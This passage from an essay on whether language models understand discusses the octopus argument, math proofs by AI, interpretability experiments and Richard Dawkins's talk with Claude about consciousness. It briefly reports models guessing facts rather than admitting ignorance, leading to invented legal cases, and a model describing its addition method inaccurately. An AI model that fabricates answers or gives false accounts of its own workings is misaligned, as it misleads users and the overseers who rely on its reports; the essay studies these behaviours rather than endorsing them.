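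One reply is that the octopus learns from too little language. It overhears two people, whereas a language model trains on an enormous body of text that includes accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can answer that good advice is still only form, but the bear example was meant to show that a lack of meaning would eventually cause a visible failure. If the advice can be good and the meaning still absent, the argument rests on a definition of meaning and no longer predicts any failure.

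Another reply is that modeling what a text is about may be the best way to predict it. Suppose a character in a story moves a coconut from a basket to a hut and then goes to fetch it. A program that keeps track of the coconut will predict the next sentence better than one that only tracks which words often appear together. Training rewards better predictions, so it could produce such a program, but experiments would have to show whether it does. The original argument also covers only systems that learn from form alone, and many current models train on images too.

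More recently, Bender (2026) has argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" lumps together chess programs, protein-structure prediction, machine translation and language models, and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. This caution is useful even for people who are more impressed by the models than she is, because a proof that an AI system found in 2026 is poor evidence about what ChatGPT understood in 2022.

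### Three senses of "understand"

*Understanding Is a Process* treats understanding as having several dimensions, each needing its own tests. Much of the disagreement over chatbots comes from failing to distinguish between performing well on new problems, having internal representations that correspond to the subject, and consciously understanding it.

If understanding means performing well on new problems, the best current models understand a good deal of mathematics. OpenAI's model solved an open problem in May 2026, and AI systems solved more that autumn. They could not have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them. Proofs are also less prone than most text to the ELIZA effect. ELIZA's reply "What makes you think I hate you" seems perceptive because the reader supplies the insight, but a reader's goodwill cannot fill a gap in a proof, and a computer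 can check a formal proof line by line without any reader.

The same kind of model can do badly at other tasks. When some leading models don't know a fact, they often guess instead of saying so, which is how the lawyer Steven Schwartz came to file invented cases. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5 could play a convincing young person when the prompt described one, but mostly failed when the prompt gave it the goal without a method. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what appearing human would take. These failures don't count against the proofs, but they do mean that skill in one area is weak evidence of skill in another, which is less true of people.

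Researchers try to determine whether a model has internal representations that track its subject by looking inside it at how it produces its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between the question and the answer "Austin", they found activity in the network that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". ELIZA had no internal representation of hating that an experimenter could have replaced in this way.

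Arithmetic provides better evidence for the skeptics. *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'—and It's Barely Thinking at All* describes studies in which models learned one set of rules for multiplying numbers between about 200 and 210 and other sets for other ranges. A model like that lacks the general idea of multiplication that a child eventually gets. But people also memorize their times tables and use a different method for larger numbers, so using several methods doesn't rule out understanding. The title overstates the evidence, which suggests that the models' representations are good for some subjects and poor for others. How often a model guesses doesn't help much here, because it might have no internal sign that it lacks an answer, or might have one and answer anyway.

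The Anthropic researchers also asked their model how it had added two numbers. Its answer described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. The model had actually used two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. Its explanation was a plausible account of addition but didn't match what it had done.

That is a serious problem for anyone looking for conscious understanding, because so much of the evidence is what models write about themselves. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, by the science writer Gleick, recounts how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking with Claude and asked what it was like to be Claude. Claude replied that it didn't know with any certainty whether it had an inner life. Dawkins then gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and found its response so subtle that he told it, "You may not know you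 are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

Dawkins's evidence is better than anything ELIZA's users had. Discussing an unpublished novel well is a real achievement, and if consciousness depends on what a system can do and not on what it is made of, as some philosophers think, such abilities should make it somewhat more likely that the system is conscious. But Dawkins moved from the first sense of understanding straight to the third. With animals, people can also point to nervous systems and an ancestry like their own, whereas with a language model they have mainly its words. The model learned those words from people describing their own experience, very likely including the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat, to which Dawkins's question alluded. A model trained on such writing would probably produce thoughtful sentences about its inner life whether or not it had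 one, so the ELIZA argument is at its strongest here. The argument also applies to denials. The early ChatGPT's reminders that it was only a language model were not evidence that it had no inner life, because OpenAI had trained it to give them.
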